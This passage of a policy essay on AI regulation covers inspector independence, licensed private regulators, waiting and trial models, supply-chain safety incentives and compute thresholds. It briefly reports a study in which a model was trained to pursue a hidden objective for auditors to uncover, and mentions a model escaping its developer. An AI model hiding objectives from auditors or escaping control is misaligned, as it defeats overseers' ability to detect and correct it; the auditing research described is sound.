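| Boeing before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office | Boeing or the FAA |
| Nuclear peer inspection | INPO | All owners, through dues | The nuclear regulator runs its own inspections | INPO |
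| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | The regulator, on paper |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The regulator |

Each condition depends on the others. If plants chose their auditors but a central pool paid them, auditors known to be lenient would still get more work. If the state assigned auditors but nobody rechecked their readings, a plant could bribe its auditor. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. A regulator that never finds out which auditors are dishonest can make little use of its power to remove them.

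The state also has to act on what it learns, as the pattern of cleaner plants in Gujarat shows. And somebody must be able to check whether the inspector was right. That was fairly easy in Gujarat, where a college could repeat the measurement with the same instrument in the same chimney. It is much harder for AI models, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

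### Licensed regulators for AI

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, but some proposals would give private inspectors a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

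Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry gives private companies decisions that belong to voters. Under their proposal, a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. These regulators can write rules, monitor their clients' data and impose fines. An AI company chooses among them and can switch. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

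For dangerous biology, the government would license companies that do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would decide whether a company's methods justify high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help make biological weapons. Every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed company.

This improves on the Boeing arrangement because a private regulator with several clients can survive losing one, whereas a Boeing engineer had a single employer. The regulator could also pay higher salaries than a government can, and would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. But the developer still chooses and pays the inspector, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on the government's rechecks and its willingness to revoke licences.

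Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, but they expect oversight to be easier because a government would watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies. That would reduce the government's work for AI in banking or hiring, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the government might have as many regulators to watch as companies. Hadfield and Clark also concede that a competitive market among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI.

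Results are also hard to measure. A city can count car crashes, but a government can't wait for an AI-assisted epidemic to find out that a private regulator has failed, and the absence of one would be little evidence that the regulator was doing well. The expert group would therefore have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the expertise the government was short of. It would need fewer experts than a full agency, so private regulators could reduce the shortage without ending it.

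The paper cites the 737 MAX crashes as a warning and blames them mainly on underfunded oversight. Under its plan, fees from developers would pay for part of the checking, which would ease the funding problem. But if the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was right about regulatory capture, a well-funded agency could still be too friendly to the companies, and also to the private regulators the plan would add.

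### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's plan would shield certified developers from lawsuits over misuse. It drew on an earlier version of this idea, but developers could choose whether to take part. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would audit each developer once a year. The commission would periodically review the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any that had been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

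The developer would again choose and pay the inspector, and could also choose to have none, which limits how strict a certifier can be. In Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, the cheapest response to strict liability cost $60 million on average. If certification removed all of that liability, the developer would join only if the required precautions and fees came to less than $60 million. A certifier could require the $50 million safety programme but not the $200 million one, which was best for society. Ball expects corporate customers to value the certificate too, which would raise the limit. Hadfield and Clark's plan has no such limit, because developers must take part.

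Certification would also block some lawsuits that might otherwise expose a lax certifier. Unlike a recheck, a lawsuit does not depend on the government's budget or political will. Ball's exceptions for serious misconduct would help only victims who could find evidence of it.

Ball allows for weaker protection, such as limiting it to smaller harms or letting a victim prove that the developer was careless. A bill in Ohio takes the second approach. According to Hadfield and Freedman in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, courts would presume that a developer took reasonable care if a licensed private body had verified its model, unless the victim proved otherwise. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such bodies, and Ball was a fellow there. The Ohio approach seems safer than full protection because courts could still act as a second check.

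Ball's proposals for keeping certifiers independent deal mainly with their staff. Much of the expertise would have to come from AI companies, so he suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier itself would still have an interest in keeping its clients.

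### Competing by being lenient

When customers choose their inspector, they may choose the one that finds the fewest problems. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often. Companies that issue bonds pay for their credit ratings, and Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the rating agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the rating agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

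A simple calculation shows why this could be worse with frontier AI. Suppose a private regulator has n clients that each pay the same fee, and one of them will leave unless the regulator overlooks a fault. If the regulator is honest, it keeps n − 1 fees. If it is lenient, it keeps all n, unless a government recheck finds the fault and ends its licence. With r as the chance of that, leniency is worth (1 − r) × n fees on average, so honesty pays only if

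r > 1/n

At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, a private regulator would need more than five clients to earn more by being honest than by being lenient. With ten clients at $10 million each, an honest regulator that lost one client would keep $90 million, while a lenient one with a 20% chance of losing them all would keep $80 million on average. With three clients, the figures would be $20 million for honesty and $24 million for leniency. If several regulators share a handful of frontier developers, each may have only one or two clients. The government would then have to recheck more than half of the work of a regulator with two clients, and all the work of a regulator with one, and find the fault each time.

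Hadfield and Clark offer several safeguards. Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but all would have to achieve the results set by the government. Governments could limit each regulator's market share and make switching easier, and regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheat. Easier switching protects developers from an overpriced regulator but also makes developers' threats to leave more credible.

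Ball's main safeguard is to punish a lenient certifier's clients too. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency, since it could lose its own protection after another client's disaster. This is a clever way to discourage certifiers from competing on leniency, but such a severe penalty may be hard to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, and its collapse left only four large firms to audit big companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over its sale of illegal tax shelters, by many accounts partly because they feared leaving only three. A commission might likewise hesitate to revoke a licence if that would strip half the AI industry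 of its legal protection. Ball also leaves open how soon an innocent developer could regain protection by moving to another certifier, and if it took only a week, developers would have little reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

The reform that worked in Gujarat stopped firms from choosing their own inspectors. A government could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay licensed inspectors from the pooled fees and assign them itself. Inspectors would then not lose clients by being honest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an inspector needs time to learn a client's business, which is surely true of AI. But inspectors who no longer had to please developers might become slow or needlessly expensive. They could still compete for a larger share of the work by being accurate.

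Scoring accuracy would require a different method, because AI has no equivalent of the second chimney reading. One way is to plant a fault in a model and see which inspectors find it. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. A government could have a university run such tests on its licensed inspectors, much as Gujarat's regulator relied on engineering colleges. It would also have to make developers give the inspectors enough access.

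## When should rules be made if the harms are still uncertain?

Inspectors can only look for faults that somebody has thought of, and nobody may know yet what the serious faults of a new technology are. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, millions of people may depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought that the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsealed roads.

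Collingridge doubted that forecasts would improve much, so he advised governments to prefer decisions that they could cheaply reverse.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI system would bring society a benefit of 20 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it would cause an irreversible loss of 300. Releasing it now has an expected value of 10, which is the benefit of 40 minus an expected loss of 30. A regulator could instead make the developer test it privately for one period and release it only if it proves harmless. Society would then give up the first period's benefit and have a 90% chance of getting 20 in the second, for an expected value of 18.

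Now suppose officials could withdraw the system after one period if it proved harmful, which would limit the loss to 100. Releasing it now would bring benefits of 20 in the first period and 18 on average in the second. Subtracting the expected loss of 10 leaves a total of 28.

| If the system is harmful | Release now | Test for one period first |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible loss of 300 | 10 | 18 |
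| Loss of 100, then withdrawal | 28 | 18 |

The regulator should therefore wait in only one of the two cases, although the chance of harm is the same in both. Being able to withdraw a system helps only if officials act before it has done much damage. If the loss in the first period were more than 200, testing first would be better even if the system could be withdrawn.

The value of waiting also depends on how many harmful systems the test catches. In the irreversible case, a test that catches only half of them makes waiting worth just 4, because society gives up a period of benefits and still takes half the risk. The test has to catch about 71% of them for waiting to be better than immediate release.

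In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a whole economy in which society gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous, and some industries may be unable to give it up if it is. They find that industries should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, they find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

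Faster growth in a technology's benefits and dangers can strengthen the case for testing first. In the example, if the second period's benefit and the possible irreversible loss both double, to 40 and 600, releasing now is worth nothing and testing first is worth 36. If both halve, releasing now is worth 15 and testing first only 9. With fast growth, most of the benefits and danger lie in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little and the information from testing is worth more.

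According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular industries. A single rule for every industry would help but would generally not be enough, since misuse can do more damage in some than in others.

In their model, people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that the conclusion tends to reverse if people learn by using the technology, because faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, gives misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to judge in a laboratory. If private testing taught the regulator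 nothing in the example, waiting would only waste the first period.

Gans is probably right about these harms. The argument is much weaker for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because testers can check the instructions it gives without releasing the model, and the first evidence from real use could be an epidemic. The same model may pose both kinds of risk, so a regulator may have good reason to allow its release for some uses but not others.

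### A small trial before full release

A limited trial can reveal harms that appear only in use, while exposing only some users to them. Suppose the developer releases the system to 5% of its users in the first period, and that this is enough to show whether it is harmful. If the irreversible loss is proportional to the number of users, the trial has a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 1.5. Adding the 18 expected in the second period gives a net total of 17.5, almost as much as a perfect laboratory test would give.

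Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether developers would run such trials if the law made them pay for harm. If developers agreed with the regulator about the risk and could afford to pay, a charge equal to the actual damage would lead them to choose correctly. But developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the developer in the example receives all the system's benefits and must pay for any harm, but thinks the chance of harm is 2% rather than 10%. It expects to gain 34 by releasing now and 19.6 by testing privately first, so it releases now. By the regulator's estimate, that choice leaves society 8 worse off.

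The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. A charge of 30 on immediate release would reduce the developer's expected gain to 10, and it would choose to test. But this kind of tax fails when the developer also decides how many people take part in a trial. In the model, a trial with μ users produces useful information with probability

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

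where κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, and α, which is less than 1, describes how quickly more users help. If κ is 10,000 and α is ½, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of success.

An optimistic developer expects good news from the trial and large profits afterwards, so it values the information above its worth to society. When α is ½, the trial size that a developer prefers rises with the square of the later gain it expects. If the best trial for society has 1,000 users, a developer that expects twice the later gain will want 4,000, even after paying the regulator's estimate of the harm. The additional 3,000 users face a risk that the extra information does not justify.

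A regulator that knew what each developer believed could adjust the tax accordingly, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would lead the most optimistic developers to run trials that are too large and the more cautious ones to run trials that are too small. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of users in a trial, which works whatever the developer believes. After the trial, the regulator either allows a full release or makes the developer withdraw the system. If the risk is low from the beginning, the regulator allows a full release without a trial. These rules also work when the developer could not pay for the harm, whereas charges imposed after the harm fail in that case.

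The result depends on trusting the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator is always wrong. If the true chance of harm in the example is 2%, forcing the developer to test privately first leaves society worse off by 14.4. An agency that fears blame could cause this loss often. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two do not disagree much.

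Their model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is plausible for bad medical advice, but one user may be enough to start an epidemic. If the 5% trial risked the entire loss of 300, it would be worth −11, less than releasing the system to everyone. Publishing a model's weights poses a similar problem, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

When a release cannot be reversed, the regulator in the model can only allow it or forbid it, because there is no later decision for a trial to inform. The model omits private testing before anyone outside the company has access, although such testing is most valuable when a release is irreversible.

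Governments already use limited trials in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, which let firms test new products on a few customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. Developers sometimes run trials even when the law doesn't require them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

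### The case for leaving new technology to the courts

All these calculations require someone to estimate the harm. The law professor Gregory Dickinson thinks legislatures are usually bad at this and should seldom try. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case on matters such as negligence and contracts, adapts to new technology better than early statutes do. For example, the law on fraud still applies when someone uses a chatbot to commit it.

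Dickinson finds that people first marvelled at printing, film, comic books and video games, then feared them, and then passed laws against them. Such laws can protect large companies from competition. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, for example, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there, while its larger rivals could afford to comply.

Early statutes also go out of date, and agencies find their own rules hard to amend. Two American examples support Dickinson on this point. Some workplace limits on toxic substances have not changed since 1971. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, one of the article's case studies, before the web existed, and prosecutors later used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service. The Supreme Court rejected that broad reading only in 2021.

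The argument works best for harms that courts can correct as they arise. In the waiting example, leaving a system to the courts means releasing it now. That is worth 28 if a lawsuit can stop the harm after one period, but only 10 if the harm is irreversible. Courts also often take longer than one period, as they did with asbestos, and a developer that causes a very large harm may be unable to pay the damages.

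The historical examples are also a poor guide to irreversible harm, since most concern things people read, watched or played. A country that regulated comic books too lightly could tighten its rules later. Dickinson accepts some new legislation but wants it to be rare, modest and general. A duty to test any product that could kill thousands of people, whatever the technology, would fit that description better than a statute about chatbots.

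Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, would divide regulation between courts and legislatures. They call a technology risky if people know what kind of harm it can do but not how likely the harm is. They would leave these technologies to courts, because each lawsuit brings judges facts they don't have to gather themselves. American courts regulated early cars this way. They first applied the rule for horsemen, who had to look and listen at railway crossings. When accidents kept rising, they required drivers to stop as well.

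Kołacz and colleagues call a technology uncertain if nobody can foresee what kind of harm it may do. In 1898, for example, nobody could have calculated the chance that the discovery of radium would lead to a nuclear bomb. They see the right amount of caution as a question of how much uncertainty society will tolerate, because past lawsuits offer no guidance and no expert can work out the answer. They think an elected legislature should answer that question and decide which technologies are uncertain. It can leave the others to the courts by doing nothing.

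They would therefore leave self-driving cars to the courts and 3D printing to the legislature. They admit that a technology can move from one group to the other. The internet's dangers were uncertain in 1969, but the main ones are now familiar.

This scheme ignores how large a harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. It is well known that an AI model might help a terrorist start an epidemic, and the doubt is mainly about how likely that is. The scheme defines this as a known risk and leaves it to the courts, which would learn about it from the victims. It also assumes that victims sue, but if the harm is spread thinly, as Gillette and Krier pointed out, their information never reaches the judge. Legislatures should therefore also deal with known risks whose harm would be irreversible or would seldom lead to a lawsuit.

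### Rules that gather information

A legislature that does not yet know what rules to set can start by requiring developers to disclose information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced AI models. To register a model, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size, what data and how much computing power went into training it, what tests the developer ran, and what the developer knows about the model's abilities and dangers. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential and use it to build up its own expertise.

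Companies that buy access to a model would have to check that it is registered or face penalties, much as American employers must check that new hires may legally work in the country. This would save the government much of the enforcement work and would also cover foreign developers that want American customers. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend the other developers' registrations and quickly cut off their sales.

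That power could be worth more than the information because it makes harm easier to stop. In the waiting example, releasing now is worth 10 if nobody can stop the harm and 28 if officials can stop it after one period. If the register gave officials at least a 45% chance of stopping the harm at that point, releasing now would be better than testing first.

But suspending a registration would not stop people from running copies of a model whose weights they had already downloaded. It would also do little about a model that escapes from its developer before anyone has bought it, as happened in July 2026. And developers can disclose only what they know. Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid studying their own products applies here too, although confidential disclosure threatens them less than evidence that victims can easily obtain.

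Hadfield would also register AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent running an online shop might sign contracts with suppliers who don't know who is responsible for it. If a public record linked each agent to a responsible person or company, the suppliers would know whom to sue. Registration would thus help the common law play the role Dickinson wants for it.

Lawmakers can also give a rule a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws let legislators act early and then use what they learn. But a vote on renewal may have little to do with what anyone has learned. The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire after ten years, when insurers were supposed to have enough experience of reactors. Congress has kept renewing it for more than six decades because the industry came to depend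 on it.

Safety rules can have the opposite problem, because the firms they bind gain if the rules lapse. The federal programme that checked high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorists expired in July 2023, after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote to extend it, although nobody had shown that the plants no longer needed checking. A clause that required a review on a set date, but kept the rule in force until the legislature voted to end it, would prevent such lapses, though it would also make outdated rules harder to remove.

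Legislators can also act early by tying a requirement to a measured ability rather than a date. A law could, for example, require a developer to add certain safeguards once tests show that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A legislature that had passed such a law in early 2025 would not have needed to guess when the law would apply. It would have placed little burden on OpenAI until June 2026, when the company reported that one of its models had reached that threshold.

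It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to find that its model falls just short, and even honest tests can miss an ability that users later discover. The consequences of crossing the threshold also have to be clear in advance. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A threshold that a company sets for itself is useful as a warning, but the company can also change what happens when the threshold is crossed.

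### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that a company that trains a model with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones be legally required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. He worries that models could eventually improve one another without human involvement or understanding. An agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, but he opposes a general pause.

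The wait is a cautious rule of the kind Collingridge recommended. It does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and lawmakers could repeal it easily. It also applies inside the company, where rules about selling or releasing a model have no effect. A law that set a minimum wait and let the agency lengthen it would limit the damage from regulatory capture, because even a captured agency could not go below the minimum.

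Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. But it is not many times longer, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

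Both estimates come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If they are roughly right, the wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Its value then depends mainly on what testers can learn in 60 days. If testers cannot reliably tell whether a model is safe to use in research, the wait is like the poor test in the waiting example, which delayed the benefits and removed only part of the danger.

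Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, each too small to count as a significant increase in ability. In his estimate, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is probably easier to measure than ability. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects arguments over individual decisions because the science of assessing models' risks is still so poor.

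Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It agrees with Shavell's case for using both regulation and liability.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference between this period and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. A developer that is alone in waiting 60 days may fall behind rivals that do not wait. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

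## Which companies in the AI supply chain should safety rules bind?

Which companies a law should cover depends partly on who can prevent the harm, and many companies shape an AI product before it can hurt anyone. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces a chain from chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computers, through suppliers of training data, model developers, companies that build applications and platforms that distribute them, to users. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers, trains the Gemini models and sells products that use them. Companies called adapters fit a developer's model to a particular task, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data such as legal documents).

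An old legal principle puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a chatbot invents medical advice and a patient follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the adapter could have added warnings, and the patient could have asked a doctor. People will disagree about which was cheapest. Curl and Rozenshtein think the principle puts the duty on developers and adapters for unpredictable failures and on users for deliberate misuse. A duty on users suits fraud better than terrorism, because someone planning a massacre will ignore it. Fine-tuning can also make it hard to tell whose work caused a fault, because it changes the developer's model itself (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*).

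Rules are easiest to enforce on companies near the start of the chain because there are few of them. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the market for AI chip design, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Cloud companies already measure what each customer uses, and they can cut a customer off at once. But a limit on chips restricts medical research as much as weapons research. Rules that treat safe products differently from dangerous ones have to apply further along the chain, to the companies that develop or adapt AI models.

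### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A rule for one company changes what the others do, because they share the product's revenue and can leave the safety work to one another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can go wrong. In their simplest model, a developer brings an AI model to safety level b₀ at a cost of c₀b₀². An adapter then raises it to b₁ at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)². The squares mean that each further bit of safety costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rb₁. If the developer's share of it is δ, the profits are:

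Developer: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

The adapter moves last, and adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue:

b₁ − b₀ = (1 − δ)r / 2c₁

This amount doesn't depend on b₀. The developer can therefore expect each unit of safety it adds to raise the final level by one unit, and it stops at

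b₀ = δr / 2c₀

Suppose the two companies split revenue equally, r is 4, and both cost numbers are 1. Each company then adds 1 unit of safety, so the finished product has 2 units, and each earns a profit of 3.

Now suppose a law makes the adapter responsible for bringing the finished product's safety to at least 1.8, below the 2 it had before. If the developer does no safety work, the adapter must do all 1.8 units to stay in business. It does so, because the work costs 3.24 and its share of revenue is 3.6. The developer also receives 3.6, at no cost, which is better than its old profit of 3. It therefore stops doing safety work, and final safety falls to 1.8.

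The same thing happens at any required level F between 1.5 and 2. The developer earns 2F by doing nothing, which is more than 3 when F is above 1.5. The adapter can do all the work without a loss as long as 2F is at least F², which holds up to F = 2. A requirement just above 1.5 lowers safety the most, by almost a quarter.

A stricter rule that requires a final safety level of 2.5 works because the adapter can't profitably meet it alone. If the adapter provided all the safety itself, it would spend 6.25 to earn 5, so it would quit. The developer therefore has to contribute just enough safety, b₀, for the adapter to break even, which means (2.5 − b₀)² = 5, or b₀ of about 0.26. A requirement above 8 would leave no profitable way to make the product at this split.

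| Requirement | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Adapter must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1, adapter 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer must reach 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

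Combining the weak rule for the adapter with a minimum of 1 for the developer restores the original safety level. As the theorem of second best would suggest, the adapter's rule does harm only while the developer is free to respond to it. A minimum of 1.5 for the developer alone achieves the same safety as the strict rule for the adapter, and leaves the two companies with more total profit because they share the work more evenly.

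In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more, which is the most surprising result. They can't achieve this by themselves, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so each would gain by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some share of the revenue, slightly higher minimums for both can leave both better off. They suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

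The paper also lets the two companies bargain over the revenue split after they learn the rules and before they spend anything. If they choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, as in the paper's worked example, then under the weak rule of 1.8 the developer would take about 89% of the revenue and do half the safety work. Final safety would still be only 1.8, and the adapter would just break even. Simulations suggest that other common ways of bargaining lead to the same kind of failure.

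A regulator that knew how safe products already were would not set a requirement slightly below that level. The danger is more realistic when one requirement covers many industries. In one of the paper's examples, three adapters use one developer's model, and a single requirement for all three makes two of their products less safe. The result assumes that an adapter can do whatever the developer left undone. Nobody has tested the result on data from real companies.

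### Why another model finds no such harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a more reassuring model, in which minimum safety levels never reduce safety, whether they apply to the developer or to its customers. The example is competing travel agencies that use one developer's chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has its own reason to pay for safety training.

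Let s be the safety that the developer has already provided and k what an agency adds. In a simplified form of Tsoy's equation, the agency chooses k to minimise the sum of its expected losses from accidents and its spending on safety:

H/(s + k)^β + λk

Here H is the size of the losses, β describes how quickly safety training reduces them, and λ is the cost of each unit of training. If the developer has not already done enough, the agency adds safety until

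s + k = (βH/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so the agency aims for the same total whatever the developer did. With H at 100 and both β and λ at 1, that total is 10. The agency adds 6 if the developer provides 4, and 10 if the developer provides nothing. A legal minimum of 8 doesn't make the product safer, because the agency would make up any shortfall below 10 anyway, but a minimum of 12 does.

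The two models differ mainly in how an adapter responds when the developer does less on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the adapter normally adds a fixed amount of safety regardless of what the developer does, because its costs climb steeply as it adds more while each unit earns the same revenue. A legal minimum forces the adapter to make up any shortfall, so the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so the agency makes up the shortfall even without a legal minimum.

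The timing of payment also affects the developer's incentive to do safety work. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it can charge for some of the work it has saved the agencies. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share beforehand, so once the legal minimum determines the final safety level, any extra work it does saves the adapter money but earns the developer nothing.

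Tsoy also gives competition between adapters as a reason for the different results. Competition makes each agency spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot helps it take customers from its rivals. But this changes the level of safety the agencies aim for rather than their willingness to fill the gap, so it seems less important here.

Tsoy's developer may still do too little safety work. Suppose $600,000 of work would save ten agencies $100,000 each. If the developer can recover only half of the savings through its fees, it would receive $500,000, less than the work costs, so it doesn't do the work, although the industry would gain $400,000 overall. A minimum safety requirement for the developer can correct this, but one that is too strict may drive it out of the market.

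Tsoy's assumptions suit the travel agencies, which can test a chatbot on their own customers' questions and correct its mistakes. They are much less suitable if the danger is a hidden flaw in the developer's model that the adapter cannot find. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Both models also assume that unsafe products cost the companies money, but an epidemic would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. For such harms, the law has to bind the developer, and in both models a moderate minimum for the developer does not reduce safety.

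Rules with aims other than safety can also change how much work adapters do. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies two competing firms that fine-tune one developer's model. Policies that push down the firms' prices can reduce what they gain from fine-tuning, so quality may fall. In the paper's economic model, such policies help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive, while policies that strengthen competition over quality always help consumers.

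### Compute thresholds

A law that binds developers still has to define which ones. One way is to set a compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The most common threshold in American laws is 10²⁶ operations. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why such thresholds are attractive. Computing is fairly easy to measure, and models trained with more of it are usually more capable than others of the same type. Training on this scale also costs so much that small companies are automatically exempt. Caputo (2025) adds that governments could track which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what their next models would be able to do.

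That prediction has become less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below the threshold. Models like it improve their answers by computing for longer on each question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computation. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

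A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the US government adopted that figure in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the small, capable ones.

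Developers could avoid the threshold by disputing what counts as training. Suppose a training run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and producing artificial data for it takes another 4 × 10²⁵. The model exceeds the threshold only if the law counts both. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs that restart partway and about models that keep learning after release. If American states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in some states but not others.

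### Measured capabilities

Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous abilities and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, keep it up to date. The law could then cover a small model that can help make a pathogen and leave out a large one that can't.

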